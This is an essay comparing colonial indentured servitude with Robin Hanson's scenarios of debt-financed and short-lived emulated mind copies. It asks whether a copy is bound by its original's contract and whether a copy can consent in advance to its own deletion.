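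English apprentices faced milder rules under similar contracts. Galenson points out that an apprentice typically paid the master at the start and received training over the following years, so leaving early meant losing training he had already paid for. An indentured servant received the passage first and could gain by disappearing. Servants may have wanted courts to punish runaways in general, because otherwise nobody would have paid their fares. Grubb (1997), in *Does Bound Labour Have To Be Coerced Labour?*, compares this to wanting the police to enforce a speed limit that you would happily break yourself. The comparison explains why people might accept some penalty for leaving, but it does not show that they would have accepted the penalties that colonial legislatures chose.

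### What decided the length of a term

All migrants owed roughly the same amount, so Galenson expected the more productive ones to pay it off faster and get shorter terms. He tested this on two sets of English contracts, covering 812 servants from 1683–84 and 3,187 from 1718–59. Adults nearly always served four years, and fewer than 2 per cent of contracts in either set were shorter than that. Terms varied more for servants under 21, so he focused on them. The table gives his estimates for the later set, with other characteristics held constant.

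| Characteristic | Compared with | Effect on the term |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15 | Aged 20 | 26 months longer |
| Aged 17 | Aged 20 | 9 months longer |
| Metal or building trade | No recorded occupation | 4 months shorter |
| Able to sign their name | Signing with a mark | 1 month shorter |
| Female | Male | 2 months shorter |
| Going to Antigua | Going to Pennsylvania | 5 months shorter |
| Going to Maryland | Going to Pennsylvania | 4 months longer |

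Knowing a trade shortened terms most for the youngest servants. A skilled fifteen-year-old served about a fifth less time than an unskilled one. Servants bound for the West Indies got shorter terms because more people died there and former servants had little chance of getting land. When the price of sugar went from its lowest to its highest in the period, terms there fell by about five months, presumably because planters wanted more workers.

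Skilled adults were more likely to get cash or a salary than a shorter term, but some also bargained over the length of their service. In 1759 a 22-year-old accountant named James Corss agreed to serve four years in Antigua. He thought this was too long, and the planter gave him a certificate excusing him from the last year.

If merchants had adjusted the terms correctly, every servant should have fetched about the same price on arrival. Only two lists of auction prices for English servants survive, both from around 1637, covering 124 people. The typical price was 500 pounds of tobacco for both men and women in Virginia and Barbados. Two free passengers on one of the servants' ships had paid 450 pounds each for their passage. The difference probably covered the cost of recruiting servants and the risk that some would die at sea. Two ships are not much evidence, but Grubb's *The Market for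 Indentured Immigrants* (1985) reaches a similar conclusion about Philadelphia between 1745 and 1773, that recruiters competing for servants in Europe had bargained away most of the price differences they could foresee.

Redemptioners had to find a buyer quickly and faced restrictions on where they could look, but competition among buyers made up for the restrictions. Grubb (1988), in *The Auction of Redemptioner Servants, Philadelphia, 1771–1804*, examined 4,455 German and British contracts and found that servants received as much, on average, as free workers in the area. Grubb also estimates that about 80 per cent of a German servant's work each year covered food, shelter and other living costs, 7 per cent went towards freedom dues, and only 13 per cent repaid the passage. This is why servants needed years to repay a fairly small debt.

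These studies show that competition gave servants bargaining power over the length of their terms. A recruiter who demanded seven years from a young carpenter would lose him to one who asked for five. However, the studies contain much less evidence about whether servants understood what life in the colonies would be like.

### Lies, deaths and added years

Londoners used the word "spiriting" for getting people to the colonies by lying to them or making them drunk. Courts in London and Middlesex accused 353 people of this or other illegal recruitment between 1640 and 1708. Some may have been innocent, and many other recruiters probably escaped notice. In 1682 the government ordered magistrates to oversee the signing of indentures and keep copies. Tycko argues that this protected merchants from accusations more than it protected servants from merchants. John Ingham, who witnessed Spence's contract,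 also witnessed at least 158 others and was probably a clerk. He could confirm that she had signed, but he couldn't know what Orton had told her.

In 1684 prosecutors charged Abraham Bayly, the magistrate who had approved Spence's contract, and two of his colleagues with sending two men to the colonies against their will. The prosecutors gathered a thousand indentures as evidence, and the 812 contracts in Galenson's earlier set survive from that file. The court found all three magistrates guilty, and Bayly spent a year and a half in prison, although one historian thinks the case was politically motivated. The case does not undermine Galenson's findings about the length of terms, because a recruiter could offer the usual term and still lie about everything else.

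Many servants died before they could benefit from the bargain. About 900 people sailed for America on the Dutch ship *April* in the winter of 1817–18, after cholera had killed many at anchor, and only 531 arrived. Grabbe's *The Phasing-Out of 18th-Century Patterns of German Migration to the United States* says that voyages this deadly were exceptional and that people often exaggerated the suffering on other ships. But the danger also meant longer service for those who survived, because a planter who expected some of his servants to die early would only pay the usual price if the others served longer.

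A servant's term could also grow after they signed the contract. If a servant in Virginia became pregnant, magistrates had her whipped, took the child away and added years to her service. Galenson's data record the terms servants agreed to, so they understate how long some people served.

Servants who finished their terms had mixed fortunes. The American Philosophical Society's *What is Indentured Servitude?* estimates that only one in seven became a landowner in the Delaware Valley. Many might still have been worse off in Europe, but recruiters had little reason to tell them the odds, because by the time the servants found out, the recruiters had sold the contracts and the buyers had to deal with any anger.

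### Why the market ended

Planters in the West Indies and the southern colonies started replacing servants with enslaved Africans long before the market in servants closed. According to Galenson's *White Servitude and the Growth of Black Slavery in Colonial America*, they did so first in the fields and later in skilled trades, as the relative costs of servant and slave labor changed. Servants kept arriving in places such as Pennsylvania, so this shift does not explain why the trade ended everywhere.

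Galenson argues that the market declined because fares fell and Europeans became richer, so more of them could pay in advance. Grabbe finds that a passage from northern Germany cost up to $100 around 1800 but $30 in 1848. However, fares fell mostly after 1820, when the market had already collapsed. Cheaper travel therefore explains why the market never recovered better than it explains the collapse.

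Grubb (1994), in *The End of European Immigrant Servitude in the United States*, tests several explanations for the end of the trade against evidence from its last sixty years. He rejects falling fares, weak demand and legal restrictions, and concludes that migrants found better ways to finance the journey and that chance events decided exactly when servitude ended. One such event was the failed harvest of 1816, which sent thousands of destitute Germans and Swiss to the ports. Boyd (2019), in *The Crisis of 1816/17*, argues that European governments responded by shutting out migrants who could not pay, which cut off the supply of redemptioners.

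Lending to the remaining migrants was risky. Pennsylvania's courts did not recognise work contracts made in Europe, so a lender relied on the migrants to sign again on arrival. In 1819 a group of 385 people from Württemberg refused, and the investors who had paid for their voyage lost $4,000. The public was also turning against the trade. In 1818 James Brown bought the contracts of 22 Germans in Philadelphia and set out to resell them in Tennessee and Alabama. At Marietta, Ohio, a crowd threw stones at him and demanded that he release the Germans, and a local court set them free. These incidents come from the trade's last few years, so they may have hastened its end without being the main cause.

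Indentured servitude returned in the nineteenth century among poorer migrants. About 775,000 Indians and Chinese went to the West Indies and South America under indentures, mostly to work on sugar plantations. The practice remained legal until 1917. This supports Galenson's view that people stop selling their freedom when they can afford not to.

The legal historian Robert Steinfeld explains in *Freedom of Contract and Freedom of Person* (2002) that several colonies once punished ordinary hired workers for quitting. These laws disappeared during the eighteenth century, and immigrant servants became the only white adults who could still be jailed for leaving their employers. He writes in *The Invention of Free Labor* that people came to regard indentured servitude as similar to slavery only in the nineteenth century.

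A market economy did not require this change. England could still jail workers for up to three months for quitting, and between 1857 and 1875 it prosecuted about 10,000 a year for breaking labour contracts. Many people at the time thought labour markets could not work unless courts made workers keep their promises, since suing for damages seemed useless when workers owned almost nothing.

American judges disagreed about what made servitude voluntary. The Indiana court that freed Mary Clark in 1821 asked whether she was still willing to serve. Seven years later, in *Phoebe v. Jay*, the Illinois Supreme Court asked whether a Black woman had been willing when she signed a forty-year indenture. The court thought her master could hold her to the indenture if she had signed willingly. But Illinois law had let him send her back to a slave state if she refused to sign, and the judges said this gave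 her only "a choice of evils".

Steinfeld argues that nearly all workers choose between evils, since someone who refuses a dull job may go hungry. He thinks the law has to decide which evils employers may threaten, and that any line between free and forced labour is logically arbitrary. Calling the line arbitrary goes too far, because damages and prison are not equally coercive, as Bailey's case showed. Steinfeld is more convincing when he says that modern free labour restricts freedom of contract, since workers can no longer sign away the right to leave.

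### A copy that borrows the price of its hardware

Hanson described a similar bargain for uploaded minds in an article in Extropy (1994). He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who is deciding whether to let someone copy her. The original would keep her savings and house. The copy would start out in debt for the cost of its brain and body. Hanson thinks the original might agree if she expected the copy to earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living.

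A copy's hardware, like a servant's passage, has to be paid for before the work can begin. But unlike the migrant, who was already alive when he signed, the copy would owe money from its first moment. This raises the separate question of whether anyone can validly accept a loan in order to exist.

How long the copy would stay in debt depends on its surplus, which is what it earns in a year minus its living costs, such as electricity and repairs. If the hardware costs *D*, the yearly interest rate is *r* and the surplus is *s*, the number of years needed to repay the loan is:

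*n* = −ln(1 − *rD*/*s*) / ln(1 + *r*)

If the hardware costs 100 and the interest rate is 10 per cent, the interest in the first year is 10. A copy with a surplus of 25 can then reduce the debt by 15, while a copy with a surplus of 12 can reduce it by only 2.

| Yearly surplus | Years to repay |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 18.8 |
| 10 or less | Never |

Galenson used the same kind of calculation in reverse to estimate what servants were worth. He assumed that delivering a servant cost £10 and that the interest rate was 10 per cent. An unskilled twenty-year-old served a little under five years, so he must have produced about £2.70 a year more than his keep cost. On the scale in the table, that is a surplus of 27.

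A cut in pay would hurt a copy much more than it might expect. If its surplus fell from 25 to 12 after the first year, it would need about thirteen more years to clear the debt instead of about four and a half. If the surplus fell below 8.5, it would never clear the debt. Even if living costs stayed the same, a pay cut of 16 per cent would be enough to do this to a copy that earned 105 and spent 80.

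Such cuts are likely in Hanson's scenario. If just a few capable lawyers were willing to be copied, they could keep making copies until wages for contract law fell close to the lowest that any of them would accept. The copies already in debt would compete with the new ones. A bargain that would have bound the first copy for five years could become permanent as pay approached living costs.

Indentured servants had some protection against this. If a four-year term was unprofitable, the planter lost money but the servant still went free. With a loan, the copy would bear the loss. Migrants also paid for only one voyage, whereas a copy would have to replace its computer when it wore out. If the hardware lasted five years, even a copy with a surplus of 25 would have to borrow again for a replacement before it had paid off the original, unless it had also saved for one.

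A copy running at a thousand times human speed might have a thousand times the surplus, but if its hardware also cost a thousand times as much, it would still need 5.4 calendar years to repay the loan, which it would experience as 5,400 years.

Hanson writes that a copy made for a risky venture might run out of money and face "eviction" from its brain and body. He expects minds who regard this as no worse than forgetting a party to become more common than those who regard it as death. To discourage deliberate default, lenders might refuse to deal with any copy whose relatives had done it, or lend to a whole family of copies together. This would give a copy's relatives a strong reason to keep it working.

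In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson argues that lenders would rarely need to enslave emulations because "Debt should be good enough". Debtors may be better motivated because they choose their own jobs, and an emulation that ran short of money could run more slowly to save some. These are advantages over an indenture. But choosing a job does little to reduce the debt if every job pays barely more than living costs, and running slowly usually means earning less. If the lender could also stop the emulation from quitting before it had repaid, this would be a form of peonage.

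One alternative would be to adopt the fixed term of the old indentures and cancel whatever the copy still owed after, say, seven years. At 10 per cent interest, a lender would break even only on copies with a surplus of at least 20.5. Lenders would stop financing copies that expected a smaller surplus, including all those that would otherwise have stayed in debt for ever.

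## Is a copy bound by what the original signed?

In Hanson's example of a copy that starts life in debt, the original agrees to the loan and the copy has to repay it. The copy remembers agreeing, but it did not exist at the time. Whether it owes anything depends on whether its original could make a promise on its behalf.

Suppose an emulated translator named Ruth accepts $500,000 from a law firm and agrees that a copy of her will translate patents for ten years without the right to quit. On Monday evening the firm pauses Ruth and loads her state into a second machine. On Tuesday morning two women wake up, and both remember signing the contract. One learns that she is the original and that the money is in her account, while the other learns that she is the copy and starts work at nine.

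If the copy is Ruth, Ruth has bound herself, and the contract faces the same objections as any promise to work for a long time without being able to quit. If the copy is somebody else, Ruth has sold another person's labour, and even Block, who would enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, thinks nobody can sell a right they do not have.

### Which of them is Ruth?

Chalmers imagines that technicians upload a man named Dave without harming him, leaving a biological Dave and a digital one. He finds it natural to think that the biological Dave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and that the digital one has some rights, but not to these. Most people would probably treat Ruth's savings the same way. But if the copy is too new to own Ruth's savings, it is hard to see why she should owe Ruth's debts.

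Theories of personal identity disagree about who signed.

| View | Is the copy the person who signed? | Whose labour did Ruth promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological: people survive only if their brain or body does | No | Someone else's |
| Closest continuer: people survive as whoever is most closely related to them afterwards | Not while the original is running | Someone else's, unless the original fails to restart |
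| Psychological continuity without branching | No, and neither is the original | Someone else's |
| Branching identity: one person can continue as several | Yes, and so is the original | Her own |
| Each copy is a new person | No | Someone else's |

On the closest-continuer view, the copy's duties depend on whether the original's hardware keeps running. If it had failed overnight, the copy would be Ruth and might owe ten years of work, though nothing about the copy herself would be different. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts like this. Ruling out branching is awkward too, because if neither woman is the person who signed, the original has no better right to the money than the copy.

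Philosophers have no majority view of personal identity that a court could adopt. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 per cent favoured a psychological view, 17 per cent a biological one and 12 per cent the view that identity is some further fact. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, warns that science might also overturn whatever answer people settle on. Before anyone knew about DNA, it was reasonable to think that a man who acted as a child's father, and whom the mother accepted as the father, was the father. A theory of consciousness might similarly reveal a fact that makes only one of two identical successors the same person as the original.

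Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, argues that the question of identity matters less than it seems to. He discusses a case in which surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a new body, and both people who wake up have his character and apparent memories. The man would have survived if only one half had been transplanted successfully, so it seems absurd that he should die because both were. He can't have survived as just one of them, since nothing distinguishes one from the other. It is also hard to say that he is both, because they could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other. Parfit concludes that the man's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, whether or not we call it identity.

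If Parfit is right, Ruth should care about the copy's ten years as much as her own. That is a good reason for her to refuse the firm's offer, but it doesn't give her the authority to accept it. A mother who cares about her son's next ten years as much as her own still can't sign them away.

Other philosophers think that one person can continue as several. Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, argues that theories which rule this out cause trouble for criminal punishment, because a murderer who copied himself might leave nobody to punish. Walker suggests that people are like words. The word "the" can appear many times on a page and still be one word, and on this view both women are Ruth. He rejects David Lewis's older proposal that two people were there all along and shared one body until they separated. Either theory would let the firm say that the copy signed, but the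 copy could reply that she therefore has as good a claim to the $500,000 as the original, who also signed.

*Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?* (2023) criticises Walker's theory and turns to the law of agency, under which someone can be guilty of what another person did. An employer, for example, may have to pay for harm that an employee causes at work. This approach might hold the murderer's copy responsible, but it does little to help the firm enforce Ruth's contract against her copy. An agent normally needs someone's authority to sign for them, and the copy never gave Ruth any. The firm also doesn't need the copy to stop Ruth escaping her obligations, because it can still pursue the original.

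### What the copy remembers

The copy will feel as if she signed. Parfit's term for this kind of apparent memory is "quasi-memory". Someone has a quasi-memory of an experience if they seem to remember it, somebody really had it, and the apparent memory depends on it in the way that ordinary memories do. The person who had the experience may be someone else. People assume that they are remembering their own lives, and they are right, because nobody yet has anyone else's memories. Parfit thinks that people who could have them would conclude only that "Someone—probably I—did that."

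The copy can know from her memory what the terms were and that somebody agreed to them, but not that she was the one who agreed. Suppose the firm had inserted Ruth's memory of signing into an unrelated emulation named Karl. He would remember reading and signing the contract, but he wouldn't owe the firm ten years of work. Forgetting a promise also does not release the person who made it.

The copy shares much more with Ruth than one memory. She has Ruth's conscience, and she may go to work on Tuesday because she feels that she gave her word. Parfit points out that a man who is about to divide can influence the resulting people as he could never influence a stranger, because they wake up with the intentions he formed. But if he is torn between duty and desire, he can't solve this by planning for one of them to do his duty and the other to follow his desire, since the one assigned to duty would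 face the same dilemma. Ruth may have planned to enjoy the money as one woman and do the work as the other. On Tuesday the copy will want the money as much as the original does, and she will have to decide for herself whether to turn up.

Ordinary people do not seem to think that debts follow memories. In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) told 300 Americans about two women, Jane and Anne, whose brains surgeons swap after a car crash. Jane owed $2,000 before the swap. Of the 257 people who thought somebody should still pay, half took all the money from the account that went with Jane's original body, 21 per cent took it all from the account that went with the body that now held her brain, and the rest split it. Lawyers, accountants and bankers favoured charging Jane's original body even more strongly. Many of these people might leave Ruth's promise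 with the original, who still runs on the machine she was using when she signed. The experiment is only a rough guide, though, because copying adds a person and swapping brains does not.

Scholars have mostly assumed that the law identifies people by their bodies too. Toomey argues in *Legal Personal Identity* that contract and tort law implicitly rely on something closer to the stories people tell about their own lives. That view would favor the firm more, because the copy's story includes signing the contract.

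### One gets the money and the other gets the work

The firm might argue that Ruth took a fair gamble. On Monday she could not tell which of the two women she would wake up as. She accepted even odds of getting $500,000 for doing nothing or doing ten years of unpaid work, and people who lose a fair bet have to accept the loss.

But Ruth gambled only if she believed she might wake up as the copy. If she was sure she would wake up on the old machine with the money, she thought she was risking somebody else's time. Her beliefs may also have been wrong, so the firm would still have to show that the copy is the same person who signed, as a gambler who loses is the same person who placed the bet.

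A simpler approach is to treat Ruth's promise like a concert promoter's promise that a famous pianist will play in June. If the pianist never agreed to play, she can stay at home, and the promoter has to refund the tickets. Ruth likewise promised that somebody would do ten years of work, so if the copy declines, the original should return the $500,000. This agrees with Rothbard's view that a buyer can reclaim the price when the worker leaves, and it spares the copy a claim for damages that she has no money to pay.

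The case for binding a copy is stronger for some debts. If Ruth had borrowed money to learn Japanese, both women would wake up knowing Japanese, and it would seem fair for them to share the repayments. The copy gets no such benefit from the firm's payment.

### Younger selves and children

People often bind their future selves, and a sailor who joins the navy at twenty may have changed a great deal by the end of her service. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) thought such changes could matter. If being the same person consists in connections of memory, character and intention, and these weaken over time, it becomes more plausible that "I can only bind my present self". A promise might then lapse once the connections were weak enough. Parfit says his view of identity supports this conclusion but does not entail it.

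This would not help the copy much on her first morning, because she is as close to the Ruth who signed as the original is, and much closer than the sailor is to the twenty-year-old who joined up. Her case for release would grow stronger every year, and more quickly if the firm ran her at high speed.

Parfit also describes a young Russian socialist who is due to inherit large estates. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her. Parfit thinks she might feel that she owes her promise to the young man she married, and that her cynical husband cannot release her from it. Beck (1989) replies in *Parfit and the Russians* that the example breaks Parfit's own rule. If one self cannot bind another, the young man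 had no right to give away land that only his later self would inherit. By the same reasoning, Ruth could not give away years that only the copy would live through.

In *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, Palmer objects that promises would be useless if they faded as people changed, because people ask for a promise so that the commitment will survive a change of mind. He imagines a rich man who saves a struggling artist from suicide and makes him famous. In return, the artist promises to help if his patron is ever in need. Years later the patron is living on the streets, and it would be repugnant for the artist to say that they have both changed too much for the promise to count. Palmer concludes that promises must bind whole persons.

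He is right about the artist, who got his career in exchange for his promise, but the copy got nothing for the original's promise. A sailor in her last year may resent what she signed at twenty, but she received the signing bonus herself. The copy would do the work while the original lived elsewhere and kept the payment.

In Extropy, Hanson compares an emulation considering a copy to a parent considering a child. Parents can commit their children to some things, such as a school or an operation, because small children cannot decide for themselves, but they are supposed to use this power for the child's benefit. Even so, as Parfit observes, most of us think that our children are not bound by our commitments. The German migrants who sold their teenagers' time to pay for the voyage stretched their authority as parents, although the teenagers also benefited by reaching America.

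The copy is a competent adult from her first minute, so she needs no guardian and the firm can ask her directly. Her answer may differ from the one the firm has just heard, because Ruth agreed to a deal in which one of the women would be paid, and the copy now knows that she isn't that woman. If she still agrees, and could safely have refused, the firm has her own consent and no longer needs Ruth's.

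### Approving copies and sharing liability

Hanson expects that emulations would usually be asked before being copied. In his scenario, an emulation with an established place in the world decides whether to allow each new copy. It can ask about the copy's job, home and friends. It should also be willing to take on any of the roles itself, because each mind learns its role only after the copying. *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, adds that archived copies from just before an important event could help establish what an emulation intended and knew. A judge could wake a copy of Ruth archived on Monday afternoon and ask whether she understood the terms.

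This would protect people from being copied against their will, and careful originals would turn down some bad offers. But Ruth is still the one who approves. The archived copy could tell the judge what Ruth wanted, but the judge would still have to decide whether Ruth could agree to it for somebody else.

Lawyers are already working on a related problem with AI agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that holding anyone legally responsible for harm caused by an AI first requires identifying which AI caused it, which is difficult when AIs can copy, split and merge.

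In his Extropy article, Hanson suggests avoiding the question by holding all the copies of a person responsible for what any one of them does. He calls this viable, though perhaps not the best option. If the penalties were fines, the copies could buy insurance against each other's behaviour. Suppose a thousand copies each have a one in a thousand chance per year of incurring a $100,000 fine. With insurance, each would pay about $100 a year plus the insurer's costs, whereas an uninsured copy might have to pay the whole fine for another copy's offence.

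Insurance could refund the firm's $500,000 in the same way. But joint liability should stop at the refund and not let the firm demand the work itself from any copy it can find. Some copies may have branched off from Ruth years before she met the firm, so they would not remember the contract.

In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one commenter went further than Hanson and suggested that the law treat everyone copied from the same person as a single citizen, with one vote and shared guilt for crimes, and let them govern themselves however they liked. The commenter argued that even if some copies enslaved others, the arrangement might still be fair, because the slaves would be the sort of people who seize control when they can. Another commenter objected to a similar scheme because copies gradually become different people,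 so the law would have to distinguish members whom the group may kill from members who may leave. A supporter suggested something like child protection services, and a yearly quota of copies who could separate from their group.

The defence of slavery within the group is bad because it relies on blaming the copy for something she might have done if she had woken up on the other machine. Courts do not punish people for crimes they would have committed in someone else's position.

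### Signers who do not care about their copies

Asking the original's permission also tends to favour the wrong people. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* points out that egoists who do not identify with their copies would agree to copying with few or no assurances about what happens to the copy, and thinks many such people already exist.

Suppose the firm makes its offer to three translators. Ana thinks she might wake up as either the original or the copy, so she asks for two million dollars and the right to quit. Beth thinks of a copy as a sister and wants half the money to go to the copy. Carla thinks of a copy as a stranger and will sign for $50,000, since she expects to do only an afternoon of paperwork herself. A firm that wants the cheapest deal will choose Carla, and each copy will be another person who thinks as she does.

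When people sign contracts for themselves, their willingness is some evidence that the terms are tolerable. Carla's willingness shows only that she expects someone else to do the work. And if the copy is a stranger, as Carla believes, then Carla had no right to commit her to anything. Ana has the best claim to be binding herself, and she demands the best terms.

The firm might regret choosing Carla. Her copy would share her attitudes, so she would feel no loyalty to the original Carla, who has the money, and would see no reason to keep a stranger's promise. A firm that relied on willing workers would do better with Ana or Beth. Carla's copy would be a bargain mainly for a host who could force her to work.

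Carla would gain less from being indifferent to her copy if lots were drawn after the copying. If a coin toss on Tuesday decided which of the two women worked, Carla would face an even chance of ten years of patent work, even if she cared only about the mind on the old machine. She would probably want much more than $50,000 and might ask for a way to quit. Her copy would therefore get better terms, but the copy still would not have agreed to them.

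## Can a short-lived copy agree in advance to be deleted?

Ruth's copy would owe the law firm ten years of work, but most of the copies in Hanson's forecast would last no longer than a day. A host could also avoid the problem of who signed by asking the copy directly. Suppose an emulated auditor named Omar makes a copy at nine in the morning to check a company's accounts. A minute later the host asks the copy whether he will do the job and be deleted at five o'clock, and he agrees. Since the copy himself consented, the remaining question is whether his consent still counts at five.

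### The economics of task copies

Hanson calls a task copy a "spur". An emulation makes one at the start of the workday, and by the end of the day the copy has finished its job and either retired or ended. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in an emulation economy.

Short-lived copies, or spurs, are cheap because they do almost nothing except work. An ordinary emulation needs sleep, and somebody has to pay for its hardware while it sleeps. If it works twelve hours a day, which Hanson thinks is plausible, each hour of work takes two hours of computing, or 2.3 with one day off a week. A copy that starts rested and stops before it gets tired needs only about one hour. This fits Hanson's estimate that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The drawback is that the original learns nothing from the work.

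Hanson bases his estimate of a typical job's length on research on fatigue. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, an essay about *The Age of Em* on the blog Slate Star Codex, he says that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent for each minute of rest. After an hour, a worker performs about 6 per cent worse and needs six minutes to recover. Hanson concludes that many tasks would take about a subjective hour, so that a copy could finish before it needed a break. The reviewer gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well once. The hospital copies her while she is rested, lets the copy operate until it tires, then deletes it and starts another.

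In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working two hours a day for twenty years. But every day he split into a thousand copies, each of which did a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. The remaining plumber remembers a life of leisure, though about 99 per cent of the hours that all the copies lived through were working hours, and more than seven million copies have ended.

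Some jobs require the copy to be deleted afterwards. Hanson imagines a president who wants to justify a war without revealing state secrets. A copy of the president and a copy of a sceptical citizen go into a sealed "safe", where the president's copy explains everything. Only a yes or no from the citizen's copy comes out. If that copy could leave afterwards, she would take the secrets with her.

### Is it like forgetting a party?

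Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a task copy as something they won't remember rather than as a death. He compares it to starting a party by taking a drug that will erase all memory of the evening. Near the end of the party, the guest could think he is about to die, because the person who wakes up the next day won't remember him, or he could think he will go on without the memory. Hanson predicts that task copies, faced with the same choice, will take the second view, "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along".

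This is a forecast of what emulations will believe, and it could come true even if the belief is false. The Slate Star Codex reviewer points out that at least some emulations will feel this way, and that they will be the ones who volunteer for jobs that end in deletion. If so, task copies' calm would be weak evidence that deletion does not harm them, because emulations who feared deletion would not make task copies.

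The party comparison also fails because the man who wakes up with a hangover was at the party, while the original Omar was somewhere else all day and unaffected by anything that happened to his copy. A closer comparison is one in which Omar stayed at home while a twin, who shared all his memories up to that evening, went to the party and never came back.

Hanson could answer that the difference is only physical. If the drug removed every trace of the evening, the guest would wake up with exactly the mind he had before the party, just as he would if he had stayed at home. The blog post *My attitude towards death* (2022) defends a similar view, arguing that when someone makes two identical copies of a person, there is no fact about which is really that person, and that our intuitions to the contrary probably come from evolving in a world without duplicates. People who lived with copying might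 come to care about a copy's survival as we care about our own. That is a reasonable guess about their psychology, but a copy who still cared about his own survival would not be making a factual mistake.

Nick Bostrom uses the blunter phrase "casual death" in his book *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 18* summarises the passage, copying would be so cheap that it would often be convenient to make a copy and later turn it off, which in a sense kills a person. Very short lives might also be best for some jobs for other reasons.

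Bradley and Saad argue that this kind of killing is usually a serious wrong. They accept that a person might survive splitting in two or losing some memories, but nothing is left of a copy of Emma, their imaginary emulation, when her makers delete it completely. Common-sense morality allows people to destroy a person only in special circumstances, such as when self-defence requires it. Emma's makers can't use this excuse, because most of the copies threaten nobody and the makers knowingly created whatever danger there is. An employer who deletes a copy to save on hardware has an even weaker excuse. But unlike Emma's copies, whom nobody asked, Omar's copy gave permission, so the case against deleting him depends on how far that permission justifies it.

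Other writers doubt that copies would accept deletion without resisting. The reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* sees a "huge potential source of conflict", because each copy would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. But he adds that copies would get only as much energy and computing time as the job required, so a rebel would have little chance to work out how to avoid being erased. An Econlib (2016) post adds that employers could choose docile people to copy. A lack of resistance would therefore be very weak evidence of what the copies wanted. Hanson himself predicted in *If Uploads Come First*, his 1994 article for Extropy, that most uploads would value life even when it was hard or short. Someone who values a short life has a reason to want more of it, so his prediction gives some reason to expect copies to be reluctant.

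### A survey of people who preserve brains

McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed people who work on preserving human bodies and brains in the hope of reviving them later. They invited 46 people between April and June 2025, and 22 replied. In one question, they asked respondents to imagine the best possible emulation of themselves, or of someone they knew who had signed up for preservation.

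| Would the emulation be a genuine revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards yes | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean towards no | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 (18%) |

This is a tiny sample of enthusiasts, recruited from the speakers at a conference and their contacts. Other groups are more divided. McKenzie and colleagues cite an earlier survey of people interested in cryonics, about half of whom thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. In a survey of philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a person and builds a replica elsewhere, 40 per cent called the result death and 35 per cent called it survival.

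These questions are about whether someone survives by becoming an emulation or a replica when the old body is gone. Omar's copy faces a slightly different question, which is whether a copy dies when a host deletes it. Someone could believe that people survive as emulations and still think that deletion kills a copy. McKenzie and colleagues report that supporters of emulation disagree about this. Some hold that every branch immediately becomes a distinct person and that ending it is death. Others think that identity consists mainly of memories, so creating and deleting branches could be acceptable as long as the memories persist. The second view does not fully cover a task copy, because its memories of the job disappear with it.

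### From an hour to a year

Deleting a copy seems worse the longer it has lived. After an hour, Omar's copy has read some invoices and decided that the company keeps poor books. Losing this seems no worse than forgetting an hour of last Tuesday. After a month, he may have made a friend. After a year, he may have come to hate auditing, lost his religion and fallen in love, while the original Omar has done none of these things.

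Hanson could still describe deleting the year-old copy as forgetting. People with head injuries sometimes lose a year of memories, and we call this a terrible injury, not a death. But the injured man can learn what he did that year and resume a friendship from that year as the same man his friend knew. If the copy's friend went to see the original, she would meet someone who had never been her friend.

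*My attitude towards death* treats similarity as the main alternative to continuity. If similarity is what matters, the hour-old copy survives almost entirely in the original, and the year-old copy survives less well. Because this change is gradual, a law based on this view would need to set a somewhat arbitrary maximum lifespan for copies who may be deleted.

Bradley and Saad also mention accounts on which death is bad because it deprives someone of the life they would otherwise have had. On these accounts, they note, death could be much worse for an emulation than for a human, since an emulation might otherwise live indefinitely. The copy's age hardly matters by this measure, because an hour-old copy and a year-old copy could each have lived for centuries.

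Hanson counts the time since the copying, which is very short for an hour-long copy. This account counts the time the copy could still have had, which may be enormous, but only if the copy would really miss that future. A copy who thinks of the original's future as his own may feel that he is losing only an hour of memories, while one who has come to want a life of his own is losing that life. The length of the job is at best a rough guide to how the copy sees his future, so there is a strong reason to ask him whether he agrees to be deleted at the end of the job as well as at the beginning.

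A legal maximum lifespan, like Humboldt's limits on service, would have to be measured in the time the copy experiences. Hanson thinks copies would typically run at a thousand times human speed. At that speed, an hour of the copy's work takes 3.6 seconds, and a copy who works from nine to five by the office clock lives through 333 days.

### Agreeing at nine and refusing at five

Suppose Omar's copy runs at human speed and has finished the audit. At five o'clock the host asks whether he is ready to be deleted, and the copy, who isn't confused, says he has changed his mind. He agreed at nine because he expected to feel like a part of Omar, but he doesn't.

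Copies might rarely change their minds about deletion. One respondent to McKenzie and colleagues remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about being emulated would be enthusiastic too. Similarly, someone who is relaxed about deletion will probably produce relaxed copies. But a copy who agrees at nine has not yet experienced facing deletion as a copy, as he will have by five. Mill saw the same difficulty in irrevocable decisions.

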